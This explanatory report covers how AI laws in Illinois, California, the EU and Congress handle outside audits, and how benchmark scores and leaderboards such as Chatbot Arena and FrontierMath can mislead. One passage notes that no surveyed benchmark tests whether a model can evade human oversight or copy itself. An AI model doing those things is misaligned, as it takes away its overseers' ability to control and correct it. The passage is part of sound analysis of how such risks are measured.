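Guldimann and colleagues conclude that no current model fully complied with the Act, but they measured models against their own interpretation of it. They warn that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that its results should not be read as legally binding. At the time, the obligations for general-purpose models did not yet apply. They took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission was to begin enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

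That interpretation may differ from a court's. The Act requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness for high-risk systems, but it does not specify whether 0.83 is appropriate. That may depend on whether the model drafts letters or helps to run a power station. COMPL-AI also tests the model alone, while many of the duties concern the complete product. Suppose a chatbot sometimes claims to be human when a user asks, but a banner above the conversation always states that it is an AI. The model would lose points on the benchmark, but the company might still have met its duty to inform users. A company could also fail that duty by putting a model with a perfect score into a product that hides that it is an AI.

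Even a large collection of questions can entirely miss the subject of a duty. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code of Practice. The researchers validated this method against a sample of 597 questions labelled by human experts. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to state falsehoods as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

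The finding of zero coverage depends partly on which benchmarks the researchers chose. Nearly 60% of the questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and another 30% from a test of social bias. Evaluators usually study dangerous capabilities by giving a model tools and a realistic task, as AISI did with its simulated network, but the sample included no such tests. The study supports Prandi and colleagues' conclusion that public benchmarks alone are not enough to demonstrate compliance, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for loss of control.

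The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardized, up-to-date methods, so a properly documented benchmark result can help show that a developer has done this. A regulator can also use a very poor result to decide what to investigate. If a future standard set a minimum score on a particular benchmark, reaching that score could itself satisfy the standard, though the evaluator would still have to allow for statistical error near the threshold. Without such a standard, someone has to argue that the score shows compliance or a breach, and regulators and courts make the final judgement.

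### Scoring companies on their promises

Outsiders can apply the same method to promises that have no legal force. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary White House commitments on AI, including commitments on safety testing, security and research on social risks. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company got a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers did not count leaks, press reports or outside analyses.

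OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%, with an average of 53%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These percentages measure published evidence that companies kept their promises, which may differ from how many they actually kept. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it to potential thieves. They also note that the security commitment suits some signatories badly because they largely do not develop models. Apple signed in July 2024, at least ten months after everyone else, so it had only about five months to produce evidence before the cut-off.

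Vague promises can also make a high score easier to get. One indicator is whether a company "advances" AI safety research, and another is whether it takes steps to protect children. The researchers used the original wording, so they didn't invent duties that the companies had never accepted, but they had to decide how much research or protection was enough. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as fulfilment, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months.

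Developers' safety frameworks raise similar problems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a framework and follow it. If a developer promises in its framework to run a particular test before every major release, an outsider can look for the result in the next model report. If the result isn't there, the developer may have skipped the test, or may have run it and left it out of the report.

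## Which laws require outside audits, and are the results made public?

Few laws yet require outside audits, though an auditor with access to a company's records could find out why a promised test is missing from its model report. Illinois was the first American state to require audits of large developers of advanced models, starting in 2028. California has decided how to register auditors and recognize expert ones, but the two laws it passed in September 2026 do not require any company to hire them. The European Union already requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and the results are public. New York City's law covers only AI used in hiring.

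| Law | Who needs an outside check | Who may do it | Start | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of very large models with yearly revenue above $500 million | A competent auditor with no financial tie to the developer | January 2028 | A summary and a redacted report |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditors | January 2029 | Details of the auditors, but no results |
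| California SB 813 | Nobody | Organizations that the state designates | Criteria due by January 2028 | The criteria, but no results |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | An independent auditor that the company hires | First reports in 2024 | A redacted report and the company's response |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Qualified outside evaluators | August 2025 | At most, a summary of the developer's own report |

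### The Illinois audit

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315 as the third state law on safety reporting by large AI developers, after California's and New York's. The law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. It does not cover models below the computing threshold, however capable they are. Anthropic says its Sonnet 3.7 was below that threshold.

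The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed requires each of these companies to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Each company must also report on each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

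Once a year, an outside auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with all this. The auditor's report must explain any material deviation, assess the company's internal controls, describe the evidence and methods, and disclose conflicts of interest. Illinois does not license auditors. The company chooses its own, as long as neither has a financial interest in the other and the fee does not depend on the result.

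The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted documents. But the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid notes and copies. These restrictions protect secrets but make it harder to check a 200-page risk assessment against test records.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It makes the redactions itself to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. State officials also receive the redacted copy. If they receive an unredacted copy or the auditor's notes, the public cannot obtain these through a freedom-of-information request.

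Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty in the signed Act at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Senate's text requires companies to retain an auditor from January 2028 but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

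Levi and colleagues warn of an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. The patchwork objection is weak so far on audits, because neither California nor New York had an equivalent audit requirement when Illinois acted. Illinois also lets a company comply by meeting a federal standard instead, if the state agrees that the standard includes equivalent audits. The objection would be stronger if several states required audits with conflicting criteria.

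A more serious weakness is that the company writes most of the criteria. Suppose one developer promises to ask its model ten questions about biological weapons, and does so. Another promises a four-week trial with expert biologists but stops after three weeks. The auditor would find that the careless developer had complied and the careful one had deviated from its framework. The auditor checks whether a company kept its promises, and Illinois sets no minimum for how demanding they must be. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) accurately describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The frameworks are published, so readers can compare them.

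### How much checking lies behind a verdict?

Two auditors could both write "substantially complied" after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues tried to make such differences visible with four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit justifies. Because the grade describes the audit rather than the model's safety, a very thorough audit of a dangerous model could still earn a high grade.

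At level 1, the auditor examines one system for a limited time, with limited access to private information. This resembles the best outside testing that AI companies had accepted by January 2026. As the levels rise, the auditor gains more access, relies less on the company's statements and examines the whole organization as well as its models. At level 4, verification is continuous and designed to withstand attempts to deceive the auditor.

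| Level | What an auditor could say |
|---|---|
| 1 | "In the time we had, and relying partly on what the company told us, we found nothing to contradict its claims about this system." |
| 2 | "We checked the main claims against internal records and looked at how the company manages risk." |
| 3 | "We had enough access to be confident that the company was not hiding a serious problem." |
| 4 | "Our checks run continuously and are strong enough for rival governments to rely on in a treaty." |

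Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for developers of advanced AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Stronger assurance requires methods that do not yet exist, such as reliable ways to confirm that the model an auditor tested is the one the company runs.

The Illinois law does not refer to these levels. The access it gives auditors could support a level 2 audit, but an auditor who relied mainly on interviews with managers might reach only level 1. The required account of methods and evidence should let readers judge which level the audit reached, unless the company redacts too much of it.

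### California regulates the auditors

California's governor signed both of the state's laws on 9 September 2026. The final text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly states that no one is required to hire a verification organization or undergo an audit. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The "new audit requirements" mentioned in Fox-Sowell's (2026) news report on the signing, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, are requirements for auditors.

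Under SB 813, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations", bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider the auditors' technical skill, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. Designated organizations report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding, but do not have to report what they found at any company.

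AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not evaluate systems they helped build, and may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility at the company for the audited work in the previous 12 months.

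The auditor must give the company a report with the results, any deficiencies and the limits of the evidence, and keep the supporting records for ten years. The law does not require anyone to publish the report. The public can look up an auditor's certifications and procedures, and can report misconduct, but can't look up whether a particular chatbot passed. The state must also announce that it does not endorse the auditors on its register.

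Opponents had argued that hardly any auditors existed to register. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a letter in which the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", with no complete standards and too few resources. California lawmakers had already removed audit requirements from other bills, including SB 53, before passing them.

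In its analysis, the committee drew the opposite conclusion from the letter, reasoning that if nobody has settled who may audit and by what standards, the state can start by doing so. This is reasonable for qualifications and conflicts of interest, but less so for methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) observes that evaluations which reliably measure what assessors want to measure remain notoriously hard to build. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognized standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

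A company may also gain more from a voluntary audit than the public does. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The provision does not mention the audit's result, so a company could cite the audit as evidence of care, while customers who never sued would have no right to read it. But because the audit is not conclusive, a court can still find the company liable. An injured person's lawyers can also try to obtain the report and use its criticisms.

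### Does the registry affect academics and journalists?

Whether an outsider must register depends on whether its work counts as a covered AI audit. Such an audit must assess "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has set up for an AI system and needs in order to comply with state law. If a companion chatbot company hires a consultant to check its procedures for suicidal users, the consultant would clearly be covered, because California requires such companies to have those procedures.

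The definition is broader than in an earlier version of the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes standards for audits carried out under state statutes. The final law also covers an audit that no statute requires, if the controls it examines are necessary for compliance.

The law doesn't seem to cover most uninvited research. A professor who sends a chatbot 1,000 questions and counts the racist answers is studying what the model produces, not how the company controls it. So is a reporter who poses as a teenager and publishes the conversation. Neither usually works for a client, and the law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party".

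It is less clear whether AB 1405's ban on unregistered audits covers some outside tests. Suppose a campaign group messages a chatbot posing as suicidal users, finds that it doesn't offer a crisis line and announces that the operator has broken state law. The group has tested, from outside, a process that the company needs for compliance. The ban applies to any "person", and AB 1405 has no exemption for research or journalism.

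There are good arguments that the group could still publish. The word "internal" suggests controls that outsiders cannot see, and the auditor's duties, which include a report to the company and limits on fees and employment, assume that the company is a client. Under the enforcement provisions, the state can remove registered auditors from the registry or refer them to the attorney general, but there is no specific penalty for people who never registered. The agency could settle the question by issuing regulations before 2029. A university that a company pays to examine its compliance procedures, however, should expect to register.

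### Europe's working precedent

The EU's Digital Services Act shows what a mandatory audit with published results looks like in practice. It regulates online platforms and search engines, not AI models as such, but its audits do cover the recommendation systems that decide what users see. (Separate rules give approved researchers access to platform data.)

Each very large platform pays an independent firm to audit it at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform meets its duties on matters such as illegal content, advertising and assessing risks to society, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to explain how it will carry them out or why it won't.

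The company must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report. It may remove confidential material from the public version, but it must then give regulators the complete report and explain the removals. In Illinois, by contrast, the Senate's text guarantees officials only a redacted copy.

The first reports came out in late 2024, mostly from large accounting firms. They are some evidence against the claim that governments must wait for a mature profession before requiring audits, since the requirement gave firms a reason to build teams. The reports are weaker evidence that those firms could judge whether an AI model can help make a weapon. The law also calls for "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks, which leaves auditors to decide what is good enough.

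For AI models, the EU relies on its Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk agree to test those models themselves and also have independent outsiders evaluate them. The outsiders must have relevant expertise and be able to protect confidential information.

The Code allows two main exceptions. A developer does not need outside evaluators if it can show that its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It also does not need them if it searched early and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception deals with the shortage of evaluators more flexibly than a fixed deadline would, but it also gives a reluctant company a way to avoid outside evaluation.

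Evaluations under the Code contribute to a detailed report that the developer sends to the European Commission's AI Office. The public gets only a summary of that report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so people who use the model may never see the results.

### The federal proposals

Several proposals in Congress would create national rules. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the term ends in early January 2027. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a separate safety bill in September, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress'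 AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two outside checks. A "large" developer, with at least $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. The auditor would not need a licence. A "very large" developer, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also need a federally licensed verification organization to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate.

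The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports this division, partly because licensed experts can update their methods without waiting for Congress to rewrite the law. The division also addresses the main weakness of the Illinois audit. A developer that promised to ask only ten questions about biological weapons could pass the compliance audit, but the licensed organization could still find the developer's framework inadequate.

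The test of adequacy is open to dispute. Under the bill, the test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million, and a company could easily claim greater benefits. Nobody can estimate such probabilities with much confidence, and the bill gives no method for weighing a company's profits against other people's lives.

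The licensed organization would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Unlike the Illinois text, the bill lets officials challenge redactions in these reports and see the complete versions. If the organization discovers between regular reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it would have to tell the government and the developer within seven days, but the duty to publish would cover only the regular reports.

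The bill also protects licensed organizations from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, most organizations might refuse work where one mistake could bankrupt them. But immunity removes a reason to be careful and leaves victims with fewer people to sue. The government could punish an organization that approved inadequate safeguards by revoking its licence, but this would not compensate victims.

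In June 2026, Anthropic released a proposed framework that would require developers to engage independent evaluators and would have the government explore licensing them. The evaluators would publish their own reviews of a developer's risk report, including whether they disagreed with it and whether the redactions were appropriate. They would generally be free to publish their concerns, apart from a duty to protect confidential information. In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the developer publishes the report.

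In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic called a provision overriding some state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In June, the company had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that any such override should be "surgical".

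The effect on state law is the most contested part of these plans. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own audit duties for catastrophic AI risks, so companies would face one set of rules instead of several. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of the Act's targets. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged an earlier House draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that Congress could remove state protections years before the federal assessors and test methods existed to replace them.

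The FRONTIER Act's compliance audits would begin a year after the bill became law, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start about two months later than in Illinois. The bill's assessments of adequacy have no fixed starting date, because very large developers would have a year to comply from the day the government first licensed an organization with the capacity to carry them out.

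## How do independent benchmarks work, and when do their rankings mislead?

Independent benchmarks require no legal authority. Anyone who can pay for access to several models can give them the same tasks, count the successes and publish a ranking. But a score also reflects the evaluator's choices and some luck, so the higher-ranked model is not always better. Rankings are least reliable when the scores are close, or when a developer could practise on the test or choose which of its results were published.

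### From questions to a score

A benchmark starts with tasks whose results somebody can check. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 science questions, each with four possible answers. The evaluator writes instructions for the model, chooses settings such as the temperature (which controls how much the answers vary between attempts) and submits each question. A program then finds the chosen letter in each response and compares it with the answer key. Evaluators often repeat the test several times and publish the average.

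Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks and publishes the results, compared four programs that evaluators use for GPQA Diamond. Each program gave the model different instructions, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. These choices made little difference on such a simple test. OpenAI's gpt-oss model scored between 74% and 80% across different instructions and temperatures, and chance could explain that range.

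The evaluator's choices matter more for agents, which are models that carry out a job in many steps. An agent needs a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives the model its tools and passes the results back to it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, switching only the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

Scores can be equally sensitive to the grading method. Evaluators can check code by running it, but they often use a second AI model to grade written answers, and the choice of that model can noticeably change the score.

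Outside evaluators also depend on the companies that host the models. Epoch AI found that some hosts returned empty answers or cut long ones short. In one case, the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss got lost between two services, so the model performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator who missed such a fault could publish a low score for a good model. The problem is worst for new models, because hosts need time to fix their bugs and evaluators want to publish quickly.

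### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, designed a simple harness that treats all models alike. With that harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old messages, as its own products do, the score rose to 38.3%.

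The choice of harness also changed the ranking. The Decoder reports a score of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which is higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's score with the official harness but lower than its score with OpenAI's. The second comparison is uneven because OpenAI adjusted the settings only for its own model and reported the result on the public games.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for a later model on games that are not fully public:

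| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, and the other for estimating what a customer could achieve. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet told The Decoder that different settings are acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

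Differences this large are not typical. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight leading models with its own runs and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. Seven of the published scores came from developers. Six of those were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across the seven was about 1 point. The standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so the comparison is good evidence against gross exaggeration but could not detect a small, consistent one.

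Anthropic reported that the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024 scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch suspects that the two evaluations used different settings, but developers often don't publish theirs.

Developers also change their own methods between releases. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic apparently turned step-by-step reasoning off for Claude Opus 4.5 and on for Opus 4.6, so some of the apparent progress between the two models may come from that change. OpenAI reported results for some models on only 477 of the 500 problems because it had trouble running the others.

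### How much of a gap is luck?

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked, and another sample would have produced a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate the resulting uncertainty. For a test with right and wrong answers:

- standard error = √(share correct × share wrong ÷ number of questions)
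- 95% margin of error = 1.96 × standard error

If a model gets 70% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500), or 2.05 percentage points, and the margin of error is about 4 points. The model's success rate on all questions of this kind could plausibly be from 66% to 74%.

The gap between two models' scores includes the error in both. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(A's standard error² + B's standard error²). If each score has a standard error of 2.05 points, the gap has a standard error of 2.9 points and a 95% margin of error of about 5.7 points. A reader who sees only that one model scored 70% and another 74% can't tell which is better, because the 4-point gap is within that margin.

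The evaluator can do better by comparing the answers question by question. Two models that take the same test tend to fail on the same hard questions, so much of the luck in the choice of questions affects both scores equally and cancels out. Miller gives the standard error of the gap as:

- √(A² + B² − 2 × correlation × A × B), where A and B are the two standard errors

With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results, the margin of error falls from 5.7 points to 4.0. A higher correlation reduces it further. Suppose model A gets 350 of the 500 questions right and model B gets 370. Both get the same 330 right and the same 110 wrong, so only the other 60 questions distinguish them. B gets 40 of those right and A gets the other 20. The margin of error on the 4-point gap is then about 3 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

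Another source of random error is that a model can give different answers to the same question, and repeating the test reduces this error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that comparing models question by question leaves a standard error of about 4 points on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. Also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to 1 or 2 points. Repetition does not correct for a poor or narrow choice of questions.

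Some tests contain less information than their size suggests. MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 mathematics problems, each given in ten languages. A model that misunderstands a problem in French will often misunderstand it in German too, so the ten versions are not independent evidence. Accounting for this nearly doubled the standard error in Miller's real example, from 0.86 to 1.62 points, and the same correction tripled it on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

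AI graders add an error that the usual formulas miss. If a grader is too generous to long answers, its scores will be as biased on 10,000 questions as on 100, but the published margin of error will be ten times narrower. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) measured how much results changed with the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions. In tests on safety and political ideology, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been. The paper recommends running a small pilot to find the largest source of error before spending the rest of the budget.

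### Ranking models by votes

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard run by LMArena, ranks models by visitors' votes instead of an answer key. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The votes measure which answers people prefer, and those may not be correct.

LMArena can't simply rank models by their share of wins, because some face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sport. On the usual scale, the formula is:

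- chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A computer finds the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes. If A's rating is 100 points above B's, A's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^−0.25), or about 64%. A lead of 10 points gives A only a 51% chance, so a visitor would hardly notice the difference, even if several other models sit between the two in the table.

The method lets LMArena compare models that voters have never judged side by side, but it assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. This can fail when A is strongest at programming and the people who compare it with C mostly ask for poems. The method also needs a chain of comparisons linking every pair of models, and votes that are a fair sample of each model's performance.

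Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that LMArena's practices broke these assumptions. Their data covered 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google had 10 private models on the site in early 2025. The researchers found none from academic laboratories during that period.

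They also found that large companies received far more of the data. OpenAI's and Google's models appeared in as many as 34% of a day's votes, while the maximum for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. LMArena had also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Models that are no longer shown keep ratings based on old questions and opponents.

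Developers can train their models on Arena data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test based on Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. This is evidence that a developer can train for the Arena without making its model better in general, but the experiment can't show which companies have done so.

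The researchers had an interest in the outcome, since most of them worked for Cohere or its research arm, which submits models to the leaderboard and had complained to LMArena that one of its models appeared too rarely. They disclosed this, and outsiders can check much of their work against public data. Their estimates of how much private testing helps are less reliable. They put the gain at about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another.

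LMArena disputed the findings, replying that private testing was open to all developers, that a company does not treat others unfairly by submitting more models, and that publishing scores for models nobody could use made no sense. It was more receptive to changing how often each model appears. It had promised equal treatment on this in December 2024, but Singh and colleagues still saw disparities afterwards.

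LMArena had changed its rules in April 2025 after a separate episode. Meta had promoted Llama 4 with the score of an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version it released. LMArena said that Meta had misread the site's policy. LMArena revised the policy and added the released version, which ranked much lower.

### The best of ten identical models

Private testing can raise a rating even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer submits ten versions, each with a true rating of 1,200, and the votes give an estimate of each rating with a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 1,215 by chance. If the developer publishes only that version, its public rating will be about 15 points too high. With 27 versions, the expected error is about 20 points.

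Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling LMArena. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but four other models ranked between them. Two versions that did differ scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

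The second gap may not be entirely due to luck, and LMArena's defence is stronger here. A company that tests ten versions and releases the one people like best has probably improved its product. But the published rating is still too high if it includes the votes the company used to choose that version. LMArena can correct this by rating the released model only on new votes. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting each developer to perhaps three versions at a time.

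### Leaked questions and the case of FrontierMath

A developer can gain a much larger advantage by seeing the questions in advance. Suppose a model would normally get 70% on a 500-question test, but 50 of the questions and their answers were in its training data. If it gets all 50 right and 70% of the rest, it will score 73%. The extra 3 points are smaller than the test's margin of error, but a larger test with the same share of leaked questions would inflate the score by just as much.

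Epoch AI created FrontierMath to avoid this problem. The benchmark consists of hundreds of original mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

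Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that a separate set remained hidden from the company. It also admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The released model differed from the one announced, and the two tests used different settings and sets of problems, so the lower score does not prove that OpenAI had cheated. But because of the secrecy, other developers and the public had no simple way to rule out cheating.

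OpenAI could have gained from its access without training on any of the problems. A company that knows what kinds of mathematics a test contains can collect similar problems, or choose the version of its model that does best on them. The funding also gave Epoch a reason to avoid offending an important customer, though there is no evidence that this affected its scores.

When Epoch introduced Tier 4, the hardest set of FrontierMath problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Leaked answers are a poor explanation for progress on this scale, since OpenAI's models have also solved problems that had no known answer, including the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks that GPT-5.6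 Sol solved. But Tier 4 can no longer rank the best models, because they score almost 100% on it.

### Hiding the test from the developer

Benchmark makers can keep their questions secret. ARC Prize verifies a score only if it has run the model itself on a hidden set of tasks. Developers therefore can't earn a verified score by training on the published tasks and reporting their own results. This doesn't fully protect the hidden tasks, because testing a model through a company's online service requires sending the tasks to that company's computers.

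The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that houses CAISI, solved this problem for face recognition by having developers hand over a working copy of their software. NIST runs it on its own computers, using photographs the developers have never seen. The companies behind the leading AI models are unwilling to do the same, because they could lose their lead if someone stole a copy of the weights.

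In August 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners reported on a pilot of "double-blind" testing, in which the evaluator could not see the model and Google could not see the questions. One partner, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), headed by Miles Brundage, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark.

Google and AVERI first approved the program that would run the test. Google then sent the encrypted model to a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. AVERI sent the encrypted questions to the same enclave. The hardware certified which program it was running, so neither side could secretly substitute another. The model answered the questions inside the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test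 with its own questions.

Google could black out parts of its code, as long as software checks confirmed that those parts used only approved operations and had no route to the internet. In practice, the partners could not check all of the code this way, and AVERI accepted the exception. Google's own cloud service also helped verify the certificate, so the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. The model was small enough to run on a single chip, unlike the largest current models.

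The encryption is expected to slow the computer by less than 5%. Legal work and code review took most of the effort, and may take less with practice. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and other developers. It gave its results to Google in confidence, and no safety score for the model has appeared. The pilot is evidence that the method can work, but the public learned nothing about how safe Gemini is.

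Outsiders can't check whether secret questions are any good. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* calls an evaluator private if it hides any part of its process, and it puts Chatbot Arena in this group. Public benchmarks aren't necessarily sound either. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI judged one benchmark verified and three flawed in its latest reviews, while four others had published too little for a verdict.

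### Can AI do the evaluator's own job?

Epoch AI has also graded models on work its staff normally do, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October edition, which gave six models 11 tasks. Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to human colleagues, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with 65% each.

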